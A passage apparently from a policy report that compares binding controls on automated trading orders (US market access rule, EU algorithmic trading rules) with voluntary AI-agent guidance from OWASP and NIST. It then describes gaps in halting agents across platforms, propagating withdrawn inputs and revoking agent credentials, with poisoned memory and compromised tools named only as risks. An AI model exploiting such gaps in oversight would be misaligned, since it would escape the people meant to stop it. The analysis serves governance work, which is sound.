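Financial firms are legally required to control automated orders. Under the market access rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, a broker with access to an exchange must check orders automatically before they go out and reject those that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million in 2013 in the first case the commission brought under the rule.

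EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, size and number of their orders. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds, and the firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading. These duties apply whatever software produces the orders, including AI agents.

Guidance written for AI agents covers more kinds of work but has less force. OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes cascading failures and poisoned memory in its 2026 list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. NIST, the US standards agency, asked in early 2026 for public comments on securing agents and started an initiative on agent standards.

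| | Whom it covers | What it provides | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Brokers with access to an exchange | Checks before each order, annual certification | Yes |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Firms that trade by algorithm, and exchanges | Order limits, fast alerts, a way to cancel everything, trading halts | Yes |
| OWASP's agentic top ten | Anyone who chooses to use it | A list of risks and countermeasures | No |
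| NIST's agent work | Anyone who chooses to use it | Development of voluntary standards | No |

A contract can make guidance binding between two companies, and a court might consider the guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Other laws may apply too. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for people to be able to stop high-risk systems. That category includes software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, but not software that assesses companies like Harrow.

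### Actions that nobody has to take, or can take

Some of the missing actions are possible, but none of the finance rules or agent guidance above requires them. The notice site could tell the summariser that it had withdrawn a notice, and the ratings firm could tell every customer who received the resulting score.

The law already imposes such a duty for personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. US credit-reporting law lets consumers ask an agency to notify recent recipients after it deletes an inaccurate entry. Harrow is a company, so it would have to rely on contracts, and it has no contract with the ratings firm. The pump maker has one, and could require the firm to report withdrawn inputs within a few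 minutes.

Watching for many decisions that shift together is also optional, and in an open environment there may be nobody who can do it. Reid and colleagues note that there is no platform between the participants in such an environment, so no operator can see the whole population.

Nobody can currently halt agents across unrelated platforms or make separate registries withdraw a compromised tool at the same moment. There is also no reliable way to tell everyone who might check an agent's credential that it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly limit this problem, but agents that run for months then need new ones repeatedly.
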